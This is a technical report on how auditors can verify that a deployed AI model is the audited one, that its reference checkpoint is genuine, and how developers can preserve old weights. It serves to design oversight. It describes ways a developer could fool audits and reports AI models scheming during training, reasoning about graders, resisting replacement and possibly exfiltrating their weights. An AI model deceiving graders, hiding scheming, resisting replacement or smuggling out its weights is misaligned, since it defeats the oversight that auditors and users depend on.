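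The auditor must still take some things on trust. Users need to get N's commitment from someone other than the developer. Otherwise, they will know only that the same model is answering each time, not whether it is the audited one. FlashProve's commitment also hides the weights, so the auditor can't check it by hashing the audited files, as they could with a plain Merkle root. The auditor can instead demand proofs for the answers N gives during the audit, which ties those answers to the commitment users will see later. An audit of internals would also need a way to link the commitment to the files.

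The software's security also depends partly on trust. Anthropic and its collaborators proved properties of the protocol in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but these guarantees don't cover the fast verifier. Somebody also still has to check by hand that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match. The proofs the software generates don't hide N's architecture, and the time it takes to generate one might reveal something about the weights. According to Ticong, the code's documentation describes it as an unmaintained research artifact. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that there are no current plans to deploy it at Anthropic or anywhere else.

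Other researchers are trying to remove particular limits. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, attempts to prove answers from unmodified servers, with ordinary arithmetic and random sampling. One proof for a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) saves work by proving only a sample of layers and covers models of up to 70 billion weights. Its prototype doesn't hide the weights and uses test parameters that would not be secure against whoever generated them.

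*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes the same approach further. For a model with 7 billion weights, its method commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens the values along a path through the network. zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, takes 388 seconds to prove the whole computation. The newer method's proof gives the user the weights along the opened path. That may be acceptable for one check, but a developer wouldn't want to reveal weights thousands of times for N.

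### A certificate for the audit data only

Even when the deployed model is the audited one, the audit's findings may not describe how it behaves in use. Cryptographers have built private audit protocols that let a developer prove, for example, that a secret model is accurate or treats groups fairly on an auditor's dataset. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that most existing security definitions cover only the model's behaviour on that fixed dataset. A dishonest developer could get a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy for a model that scored less than 30% on fresh examples of the same kind.

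In such a case, the proof is valid and the deployed model is the certified one, so neither attestation nor a proof of inference would detect the problem. Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions that require a certificate to also hold for new data from the same distribution. They also present a general protocol design and prove that it meets these definitions.

An auditor of R and N can take a similar precaution by choosing the comparison prompts only after the developer has committed to both checkpoints. A model that is right 30% of the time has less than a one-in-100,000 chance of answering ten fresh questions correctly. But any sample of prompts could still miss faults that appear only on rare requests or secret triggers.

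### Models used only inside the company

Developers also run models for their own staff, either before release or with no plan to release them. Outsiders can't query these models, so they can't run interface tests or use the 598-query calculation. An auditor could recompute answers from internal logs, or ask the developer for attestation or proofs. Employees could check the attestation of the servers they use, but they would be checking a claim made by their own employer.

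A deeper problem is that all of these methods start with an answer or a server that the auditor already knows about. They can show that N is running there, but they can't rule out another model running somewhere else. Users of a public service can at least notice when an answer arrives without a valid proof, while an internal answer without one may never reach an outsider. A hidden model also might not stand out. If the developer owns 100,000 processors and a copy of R needs 25 to hold its weights, that copy uses 0.025% of the total.

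The treaty rules that Cankaya suggests would extend the approved list to internal-only systems and require developers to report models both during and after training. An unlisted checkpoint would then be a violation even if the developer had never released it, but inspectors would still need a way to find the machines. Developers have their own reason to want these checks, since an employee or intruder could tamper with an internal model. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists protection against insiders among the benefits of verifiable inference.

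The table compares the methods for a closed model the size of N.

| Method | Guarantee | Secret exposed | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests through the public interface | Statistical evidence that the service answers like the audited model, provided the developer can't recognise the queries | None beyond ordinary answers; some tests also need the audited model's logits | Usable now, but only for public services |
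| Recomputing logged answers | Strong statistical evidence about past answers, or an exact match if the server is deterministic; needs a complete log | The weights and users' conversations, to whoever recomputes them | The methods work on open models; outside auditors of closed models would need new access |
| Attestation of the served weights | The enclave can load only the committed weights; relies on the hardware and the serving software | The serving software, to whoever reviews it; the weights can stay encrypted | In commercial use for open models, with tests up to 554 GB |
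| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | The committed integer model satisfies the stated rule for the tokens checked | The architecture, and possibly some information through timing | Prototype for a 400-billion-weight model and 1,024 tokens; no known deployment at a frontier developer |

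## Checking that the reference model is genuine

An auditor can check N against a live service, because people are using it and its servers keep logs. But the developer may have withdrawn R months before the audit, leaving the auditor with only a file from the developer's storage. If that file isn't the model people used for a year, the comparison can find no problems simply because it used the wrong model. This can happen even if the real R was safe and deserved people's trust.

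### How a false reference hides a change

A comparison can't reveal a fault that both checkpoints share, so a dishonest developer could hide one by altering R. Suppose N's post-training made a harmless change b but also introduced a fault f. In terms of weights:

$$N = R + b + f$$

If the developer puts the same fault into the copy of R that it gives the auditor, so that R′ = R + f, the auditor finds:

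$$N - R' = b$$

Real training changes don't add up this neatly, but a developer could use an easier trick that needs no tampering. Post-training leaves a series of snapshots between R and N. For example, the refusal rate on 1,000 dangerous requests might fall from 98% in R to 93% in N over 50 snapshots, with a rate of 93.5% in one of the late ones. If the developer hands over that snapshot as R, the auditor sees a difference of half a percentage point, which looks like chance. The audit then misses the five-point fall, even though the snapshot is a real checkpoint and every measurement is correct.

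This can also happen without the developer intending it. A preview, a release and a patched release may all be called R, and someone may fetch the wrong one. An employee or an AI model with access to the developer's systems could also alter the stored file.

### What the EU Code asks about the reference

The EU's Code of Practice relies on the developer having the right reference model but does little to ensure this. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires "sufficient visibility into the model's characteristics", such as its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. It assumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models, and into another company's model if it has all the information a full risk assessment would require, including the weights.

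The glossary specifies that "model" means a single version when the Code compares models, so R must be one specific checkpoint. But the appendix on reference models doesn't require a hash, a date or any other evidence of which version the developer used. The Code's safety margin makes sense for imprecise benchmark scores, but nobody can say how wide it should be if the scores belong to a different checkpoint.

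Developers must also keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. The register could help them find the right file, but because it is internal, the public can't use it to check that the file is genuine. If N qualifies as similarly safe, the developer doesn't have to publish even a summary of its safety report on N.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary. It lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter's rules on reference models do not stop these companies from adding a hash of R to their reports to the AI Office.

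### A commitment made before the new model exists

If somebody other than the developer has put a date on a file's hash, the hash also shows that the file existed by that date. For R and N, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. In March, on the day it releases R, the developer makes separate hashes of R's weights, tokeniser, configuration and everything else that affects its answers, then combines them into one. It sends the combined hash, labelled "R, public release", to an outside body that dates and publishes it.
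2. While R is in service, outsiders save some of its answers along with the prompts and dates.
3. In September, the developer starts N's post-training. When it finishes the following February, it publishes a hash of N.
4. The auditor now chooses the prompts and texts for the comparison.
5. The developer opens both files to the auditor in a secure place. The auditor hashes them and checks the results against the published hashes.
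6. The auditor runs the R file on the saved prompts and tests whether it could have written the saved answers, then compares R with N.

The developer could pass off another file as R in step 5 only if that file had the same hash, so any substitute had to be in place in March. N did not exist then, so nobody could have tailored the substitute to it.

Step 6 is needed because the developer could have published the hash of one file in March and served another. The check on saved answers is statistical and, like the tests of the deployed N, could miss a secret trigger. The auditor would have better evidence if the developer had attested R's servers or proved some of R's answers at the time.

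All this places very little burden on the developer. The published hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and hashing R's 2 terabytes would take about 33 minutes at a reading speed of 1 gigabyte per second.

The label in step 1 matters more than it may seem. In the example treaty rules that Cankaya suggests, developers would commit to every checkpoint, along with the data used between checkpoints. That creates a good record, but without labels it also lets the developer choose its reference later. Suppose the developer has commitments to 50 old checkpoints, and each has an independent 10% chance of resembling N closely enough to hide a particular fault. The chance that at least one of them does is:

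$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

All 50 hashes would be genuine and older than N. So when the developer commits to a checkpoint, it has to state what the checkpoint is for. It also has to record the dates on which the checkpoint was publicly deployed.

A developer might finish R in January, start N's post-training in February and release R in March. By then it would already have early snapshots of N that it could substitute for R, so it should commit to R before any further training begins, even if the release is still weeks away. For retired models, a hash published today shows only that the file exists today, so the auditor has to rely on old answers that outsiders happened to save.

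### Whether the two models are related

R can be genuine without being N's parent. The developer claims that N is R with one more round of post-training. This is a claim about lineage, the chain of training steps that leads from one model to another. If N came from a different model, it may have faults from training that the developer never mentioned.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, test whether two sets of weights were trained from separate random starting points. Their method relies on the arbitrary order of a network's hidden units. Swapping unit 500 with unit 7, along with their connections, doesn't change what the model computes. If two models had separate random starts, unit 500 in one has no particular correspondence to unit 500 in the other. But fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place, so the units of a model and its descendant still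 correspond by position.

The simplest version of the test measures how similar R and N are, then shuffles R's units T times and measures again. If the two models are unrelated, the original order should do no better than a shuffled one. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme for unrelated models:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as similar as the original}}{T + 1}$$

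With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test can produce far smaller p-values. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order.

Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight Llama architecture. The tests correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. The faster version gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for the related pairs they tabulate, including one whose descendant was trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the original model's training budget. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed to match the threshold the auditor sets, whatever data the models were trained on, so a threshold of 0.01 wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs.

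Comparing outputs worked less well. By one common measure of distance between next-token probabilities, Code Llama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were.

Anyone can defeat the exact tests by shuffling the hidden units of a finished model. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust test for networks in which each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights. The test pairs up the two models' hidden units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling moves both sets together, so the pairings still agree. The test also works when the architectures differ, and it could trace the layers of Llama 3.2-3B back to those of Llama 3.1-8B. Its results are not mathematically guaranteed to be valid p-values, but they looked like valid p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

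Zhu and colleagues want to expose a relationship that somebody denies, as when a company passes off a fine-tuned Llama as its own work. A developer who supplies a false R wants the tests to find a relationship. The late snapshot from N's training is closely related to N and would pass easily, as would a copy of R with the fault added. The tests also don't show which model came first, and they count two models with a common ancestor as related. A negative result is more useful. If the tests find no relationship between R and N, the developer's account is almost certainly wrong, since a developer who says N is descended from R would have no reason to hide the relationship by shuffling N's units.

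### Testing for a relationship from outputs

The tests on weights require access to both models' internals. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only prompts and answers. They send both models T random prompts that have no obvious continuation and count how often the first token of the answer is the same:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[R(x_j) = N(x_j)\right]$$

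Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often N agrees with each of a set of them, used as controls. The test counts N as derived from R only if R agrees with N significantly more often than every control does. If R and N agreed on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control agreed with N on 450, the gap would be about 7.6 standard errors, far too large to be due to chance.

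On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of its positive verdicts were correct. It may do worse on R and N. Nikolić and colleagues warn that independently developed models can look related if their training data is similar, and a developer probably reuses much of its data from one model to the next. If the controls include other descendants of R, those descendants will also agree with N unusually often, and the test may miss a real relationship.

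*Stemma* (2026) presents a test that needs next-token scores from one model but only text from the other. An auditor with grey-box access to R could use it on the public N. The test classifies both identical and derived models as related, so it can't distinguish R from a snapshot taken halfway to N either. Both output tests assume that nobody has modified a model to fool them.

### Replaying part of the training

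A stronger way to establish lineage is to check the training itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) describes a training history that others can partly replay. The developer saves a checkpoint W every k steps and records which data it used in between. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts them if the result W′ is close enough to the next saved checkpoint:

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

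The tolerance δ is necessary because rounding on graphics processors makes training hard to repeat exactly. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this tolerance makes cheating possible. They produced false histories that passed under a range of settings, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. The original scheme also saves work by checking only the largest updates, which lets an attacker influence which steps the verifier checks. They concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how training works, but they considered commitments a promising direction.

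Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set the harder goal of showing what data produced a model even if the developer has plenty of computing power to use on a forgery. They note that a developer who can choose the initial weights can easily fake a history by declaring that they were the same as the final ones. The dated hash of R helps because N's history has to begin with that exact file.

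Their method also stops the developer from designing data that pushes the weights towards a chosen result. A seed s, calculated from the data itself, determines the order in which the model sees the examples d:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,s_{rand}\big)$$

Changing a single example changes the seed and reshuffles all the examples, so the developer can't know in advance what the weights will be when a given example comes up. In the original method the developer picks the random number at the end. An auditor could supply it instead, which would also show that the declared training run began no earlier than the day the auditor supplied it.

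To check the history without replaying all of it, Choi and colleagues use a quirk of training. Models briefly remember the examples they have just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memory score is:

$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out data} - \text{loss on } d$$

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It drops just after the model trains on that text, and the effect then fades. If the developer claims that the model trained on certain data between two checkpoints, the loss on that data should drop between them. Checking 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, not counting any replayed segments.

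This can expose a false parent. Suppose N came from another training run, and the developer joined the end of that run to R. When Choi and colleagues spliced two GPT-2 runs like this, the weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no sign of memorizing the data from before it. Smoothing the join with made-up intermediate checkpoints hid the jump in weights, but those checkpoints failed the memory test.

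The method has gaps that matter for N. It can miss a modest amount of undeclared data added at a few points in training, or small changes to the weights, and either could introduce a backdoor. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which is often used in post-training, because the data isn't known beforehand. The experiments covered only small models, with at most 1 billion weights. The verifier needs the training data, the code, and hardware that can reproduce parts of the run.

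Replaying more of the training would close some of these gaps, but the auditor can usually replay only a sample. Their GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If the developer had added secret data to one of them, an auditor who replayed three at random would have a one-in-six chance of choosing it. That may still be enough to deter the developer. Cankaya describes a rule from cryptography under which cheating is no longer worthwhile once the probability of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A one-in-six chance would deter a developer that stood to lose more than six times what it could gain.

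### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to check training without showing anyone the data or the weights. Before training starts, the developer publishes one commitment to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights W₀:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{architecture})\,\|\,\text{root}(\text{data})\,\|\,\text{root}(W_0)\big)$$

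If this worked for N, the starting weights, W₀, would be R's. To check this, the auditor would need the separate hashes behind the combined hash published in March. The auditor could confirm that the separate hashes produce the combined one, then compare root(W₀) with the hash of R's weights, provided the developer had calculated both the same way. During training, the processors would hash intermediate results at every step, and devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic between machines. Without this independent record, the developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place. Once the developer could no longer change the record, the auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would recompute them and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the results match. Unlike earlier systems, this one would prove the actual floating-point arithmetic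 instead of a whole-number version of the model.

The paper estimates that the system would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but nobody has run the system yet.

| Item | Extra cost or time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making training repeat exactly | 1.6–8.2% | Figures for a 7-billion-weight Llama on eight H100 processors, applied to 405 billion weights |
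| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for optimised code; a two-pass version adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Deployable proof of concept | About 36 months | Estimate |

With the two-pass hashing code, the total overhead would be about 3% to 12%, not including the work of producing the proofs. Large training runs also often split individual layers across processors, and making that communication exactly repeatable currently reduces its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom code to avoid this loss and list 13 open problems.

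Others have demonstrated this only at a much smaller scale. According to the same paper, the first system to prove fine-tuning takes about 250 seconds to prove one step of training a low-rank adapter on a model with 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, one step for N would take more than five hours. An earlier estimate was that proving a whole training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

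The proposal also starts with the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, or models that send each token to a few specialised subnetworks, as many models with around a trillion weights do. It could therefore leave out N's last round of post-training, the only training that separates N from R.

Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a fallback for when they mature. His main plan is to recompute random samples of the work on isolated computers that release only an agreed result. An auditor of N could start from the committed R and replay parts of one round of post-training, which is far less work than checking how the developer trained a trillion-weight model from scratch.

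## Keeping past checkpoints for later comparison

A published hash can prove that a file is the real R only if somebody still has the file. Developers withdraw old models quickly. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 left the company's own platforms on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its model ID. Anthropic concedes that researchers then lose access to the model for comparative studies. A developer may keep a model after withdrawing it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has been kept or deleted.

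### What a usable archive holds

Restoring R requires its architecture and the code that runs it, as well as its weights. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the possible interests of AI models, uses "weights" as shorthand for all three. Even with all three archived, it may be unclear which system the archive represents. *Safety cases we can check together* makes this point about SpaceXAI's recommendation engine, where publishing the running weights would not show which system the company had released.

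| What to keep | What an auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, in the original and the deployed precision | Run R at all, or run the version that users had |
| Tokeniser, chat template and system prompt | Give R the same tokens it received in service |
| Configuration and adapters | Reproduce the same computation |
| Inference code, with the libraries it depends on | Start R on a working machine |
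| Evaluation records: prompts, settings, full answers and the grader | Tell whether a new score differs because of the model or the test |
| Hashes, dates and deployment history | Show that the file is the R that people used |
| Intermediate checkpoints, with a log of the training between them | Find out when a change appeared and what preceded it |

Developers can easily forget to keep the grader. If a language model scored R's answers and the developer has since replaced that model, an auditor who repeats the test with a new grader may find a difference caused by the change of grader rather than by R.

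The archive should also include a short self-test. While R is still in service, the developer records its output scores at 1,000 positions in a fixed set of texts. These scores take up only 400 megabytes, given the 200,000-token vocabulary assumed earlier. An auditor who starts R years later can run the same texts and check whether the new scores match the recorded ones within the rounding tolerance.

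### The case for intermediate checkpoints

R is the checkpoint from the start of N's last round of post-training, and N is the checkpoint from the end. Suppose tests would show that R tries to trick the graders that score its work 0% of the time, a checkpoint from halfway through the training 4% of the time, and N 0% of the time. Someone comparing only R and N would see no change and would have no reason to check whether training removed the tendency or the model learned to hide it.

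A researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, argued in 2026 that outsiders should examine intermediate checkpoints for signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer doesn't want and conceals its intentions or abilities. The researcher reasoned that a model that learned to scheme during post-training would probably give itself away at some point, because it would have to work out how to game its training and would at first do some of this reasoning openly in its chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that some of their models reason about graders during training.

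Signs of misbehaviour would fade with more training. Training punishes the misbehaviour that graders notice, which could leave a model that misbehaves only when it expects not to be caught. Length penalties discourage a model from writing out reasoning it has already mastered. A developer who finds alarming reasoning may obscure the signs further by training the model on nicer-looking reasoning.

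The researcher thinks it is more than about 50% likely that scheming would be visible during training and also much harder to find afterwards, but is less confident about the part concerning the chain of thought. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge from ordinary training, and reasoning about a grader falls well short of scheming. Scheming could also develop without being visible at any stage, in which case the extra checkpoints wouldn't help. If researchers learned to detect scheming directly in a model's internals, they wouldn't need the extra checkpoints for this purpose.

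If N has a fault, intermediate checkpoints also let the auditor narrow down when it appeared. The Apollo researcher suggests choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and showing outsiders only the training data used between them, which keeps most of the training recipe private. Another suggestion is to develop the methods on an old training run, where a leak would do less harm. Both suggestions require someone to have kept the checkpoints.

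How many to keep depends on how briefly a tendency might be visible. If the developer keeps one checkpoint every k steps and the tendency is visible for w steps, the chance of having at least one checkpoint that shows it is:

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{w}{k}\right)$$

Suppose N's post-training takes 50,000 steps. Saving a checkpoint every 100 steps gives 500 checkpoints, and a tendency that lasts 1,000 steps shows up in ten of them. Saving one every 2,000 steps gives only 25, and an auditor has a 50% chance of missing the tendency.

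Keeping checkpoints at even intervals may not be the best choice, because developers sometimes abandon part of a run. If N starts exploiting a faulty grader, the developer may go back to an earlier checkpoint, fix the grader and continue from there. The checkpoints from the abandoned part are obvious candidates for deletion, but they show what went wrong. The developer should keep at least a few of them, with a note of what it saw and what it changed.

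### Anthropic's promise, from an auditor's point of view

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward," for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. The others are users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement. Anthropic calls the promise a small, low-cost first step.

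The main gap for an auditor is access, because Anthropic promised to store the weights but didn't promise to let outsiders use them. It has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying users can still chat with the model and others can request API access, which the company intends to grant liberally. An auditor could put the same questions to Opus 3 and a newer Claude, but this arrangement doesn't include access to activations or weights. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for every model.

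The promise doesn't cover most intermediate checkpoints either. N's 500 snapshots would be covered only if the developer released them or made significant use of them internally.

Outsiders also have no way to check that Anthropic is keeping its promise. *Proof of retention* proposes a remedy based on an existing cryptographic tool called proof of retrievability. When the developer archives R, it registers a fingerprint of the file, then regularly publishes a short proof that it still has the file. Anyone can check the proof, which reveals nothing about the file's contents.

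Such proofs typically work by sampling. Suppose the developer divides R into 200,000 10-megabyte pieces. At each check, a verifier chooses pieces at random, and the developer has to produce an answer that it can calculate only if it has those pieces. As with the logged answers, if 1% of the pieces are missing, a check of 299 random pieces has a 95% chance of detecting the loss.

A check that samples pieces of a file would usually miss the loss of a single piece. The developer therefore adds some redundant data when it archives the file, which lets it rebuild any loss small enough to escape notice. Sampling also requires much less reading than hashing all 500 checkpoints in full, which would take nearly 12 days at 1 gigabyte per second.

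The proof shows only that the developer still has what it registered, which could be a file of zeros. *Proof of retention* therefore calls for an outside auditor to certify the original file. For R, the dated commitment from the day of release could provide much of the same assurance.

Lastly, the promise may end with the company. Anthropic says, in its document describing the character it wants Claude to have, that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. The same passage makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging in advance for others to take over the weights. A buyer or a bankruptcy court might otherwise see little reason to keep paying for R.

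### What other developers have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a comparable promise. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs". The other companies may well keep their old weights, since storage is cheap and their researchers have uses for them, but an auditor can't rely on that.

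OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before the company retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Six months gives outsiders more time to save R's answers, but the promise covers only the service, not preservation of the checkpoint file.

Anthropic gives GPT-4o's sycophantic update of April 2025 as an example of something a comparison might have caught. Testing that suggestion would require the versions from before and after the update. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* reports that GPT-4o is no longer in the ChatGPT app on any plan, and that the last business users lost it after April 3, 2026. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asks the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to the weights of retired models.

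Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so outsiders hold copies that it can't take back. They can compare those versions even if Meta deletes its own.

### What the law requires developers to keep

The record-keeping rules in California and New York apply to documents. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on those models, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. If they do, they must keep the unredacted material for five years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). An earlier version of the bill would also have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but the summary of the enacted version doesn't include this requirement.

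New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The amending bill, on the Senate's website, has almost the same rule. If a developer redacts a document that it publishes under the law's transparency section, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule applies only to redacted documents. The sections on transparency and incident reports mention weights only in relation to securing them against theft or tampering. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

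PYMNTS reports that New York's original RAISE Act required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. It also required test records detailed enough for a third party to replicate the safety assessment. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended transparency section contains no equivalent duty, which makes it less useful to auditors. Even the original would have been of limited help if the developer had deleted the model, because rerunning a test requires the model itself.

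Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU's AI Act requires disclosures directly to regulators. Here too, the retention duty applies to documents. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps the model's technical documentation available for 10 years after the model goes on the market. The documentation includes the architecture and the number of parameters, but not the parameters themselves. The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice also has developers keep old versions of their model documentation for 10 years. A duty to keep R for as long as N's risk assessment relies on it would fit into the Code's rules on reference models.

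### What storage costs

*Proof of retention* estimates that storing everything needed to run a model of several terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year on ordinary cloud services, or about $10,000 over 30 years with backup copies. *Model weight preservation* estimates under $100 a year for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that figure came from asking three chatbots. The calculations below assume $300 a year for R's 2 terabytes, or $150 per terabyte a year.

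Keeping 500 checkpoints of N takes 1 petabyte, which is 1,000 terabytes. The total grows if the developer also saves the optimiser state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm needs in order to continue from a checkpoint. A common set-up stores a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages of its gradients. Each of these takes 4 bytes, so a trillion weights need another 12 terabytes per checkpoint:

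$$500 \times (2 + 12)\ \text{TB} = 7{,}000\ \text{TB} = 7\ \text{PB}$$

| What the developer keeps | Size | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| R alone | 2 TB | $300 |
| 25 checkpoints of N | 50 TB | $7,500 |
| 500 checkpoints of N | 1 PB | $150,000 |
| The same, with optimiser state for every tenth | 1.6 PB | $240,000 |
| The same, with optimiser state for all | 7 PB | $1,050,000 |

An auditor needs the optimiser state to replay part of the training, but not to compare models. Saving it with every tenth checkpoint is a reasonable compromise, though the auditor may then have to replay up to ten times as many steps to reach a particular point.

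Running an archived model costs far more than storing it. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them publicly available rises roughly in proportion to their number. But an audit needs R only temporarily. Running R for four weeks on the 25 processors that can hold its weights takes 16,800 processor-hours, compared with 219,000 for keeping it online for a year. The cost of public access is therefore a poor reason to refuse an auditor, even though it is a good reason to retire R.

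### Theft and the custody of keys

Each stored checkpoint is another model that could be stolen. Storing R adds only a modest risk, because the developer is already running N on many machines and a thief would probably prefer N. Intermediate checkpoints are more sensitive. One from before the safety training may answer dangerous requests that N refuses, and a full series would help a competitor work out how the model was trained.

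The developer can encrypt the archive and keep it on offline storage. A thief then needs both the file and the key. The key may be only 32 bytes long, so a third party can hold it without storing the 2-terabyte model. This is a form of escrow, in which the third party releases the key only under agreed conditions, such as a serious incident or the developer's bankruptcy.

The custodian could also be dishonest or careless, so it is safer to split the key. Secret sharing does this in such a way that no single share reveals anything. Take a key K, a random number a and a prime number p, and give custodian number x the value:

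$$f(x) = K + ax \pmod p$$

If K is 7, a is 3 and p is 11, the three custodians receive 10, 2 and 5. Any two of them can find the line through their points and read off K where x is zero. One custodian alone learns nothing about K, because every possible key fits a single point. Real keys use far larger numbers.

Suppose the developer, an escrow company and a public institute each hold a share of R's key. If the developer goes bankrupt, the other two can still open the archive. They could also open it against the developer's wishes, which an auditor may welcome. Always requiring the developer's share would prevent this, but the developer could then block an audit by refusing to provide its share, or make R unreadable by losing it.

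*Proof of retention* describes its method as strictly safer than escrow because it creates no new copies of the model. But key escrow doesn't have to create any either, because the encrypted file can stay with the developer. Retention proofs would expose a developer that had deleted R, but they can't make the developer open the file. Key escrow lets the custodians open the file, but only if it still exists. An archive could use both methods, provided the auditor checked R's hash before the developer encrypted R.

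*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a more radical kind of split custody, in which several participants train and run a model together, each processing only part of it, and no participant ever has the full weights. A frontier developer is unlikely to train N that way, but an archive's owners might use a similar division to run R without reassembling it in one place.

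### Models too dangerous to keep

Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, argues that Anthropic shouldn't have promised to preserve model weights. He thinks it plausible that a model that has been in use for some time could turn out to have an extreme ability, for example in building biological weapons. The company would then need to shut it down quickly, and keeping the weights could be reckless because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out.

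*Model weight preservation* finds the concern fairly compelling and suggests that a promise with safety exceptions would be more believable than an absolute one. Anthropic's exception for extreme cases partly meets this suggestion, although its only example is a legal duty to delete.

Auditors would most want access to R if it turned out to be dangerous. The argument that N is safe because it resembles R would no longer hold, and somebody would have to find out whether N has the same dangerous ability. A reader of Haggstrom's essay proposes keeping such a model for a limited time in a high-security facility with no network connection, where researchers could study it before deleting it permanently. In most cases, that seems better than deleting it immediately. It would also stop a developer from using danger as an excuse to destroy embarrassing evidence, especially if an outsider had to agree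 to the deletion.

Before the deletion, the auditor could finish the comparison with N and save R's answers, output scores and average activations on a wide range of texts. These records are much less dangerous than the weights, but the auditor can't use them to run tests that nobody thought of before the deletion. Even if the custodians destroy their shares of the key, no test can show that nobody kept a copy.

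### Old software and how long to keep a model

An archived model can become unusable even if its files remain intact. The model depends on a particular combination of libraries, drivers, compiler settings and processors, some of which come from outside suppliers as closed code. An update to any of them can slightly change the numbers the model computes, and the original processors may be hard to find in ten years.

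The developer can store the whole software environment with the weights and start R once a year to run the self-test. If the results drift beyond the tolerance, engineers can fix the problem while people who remember the system still work there. They can also write a plain reference version of the model's computation, which would be slow but have few dependencies. An auditor could use it to check R on new hardware. Exact replay of training is harder to preserve because it also requires the original data pipeline and the communication between processors to behave identically.

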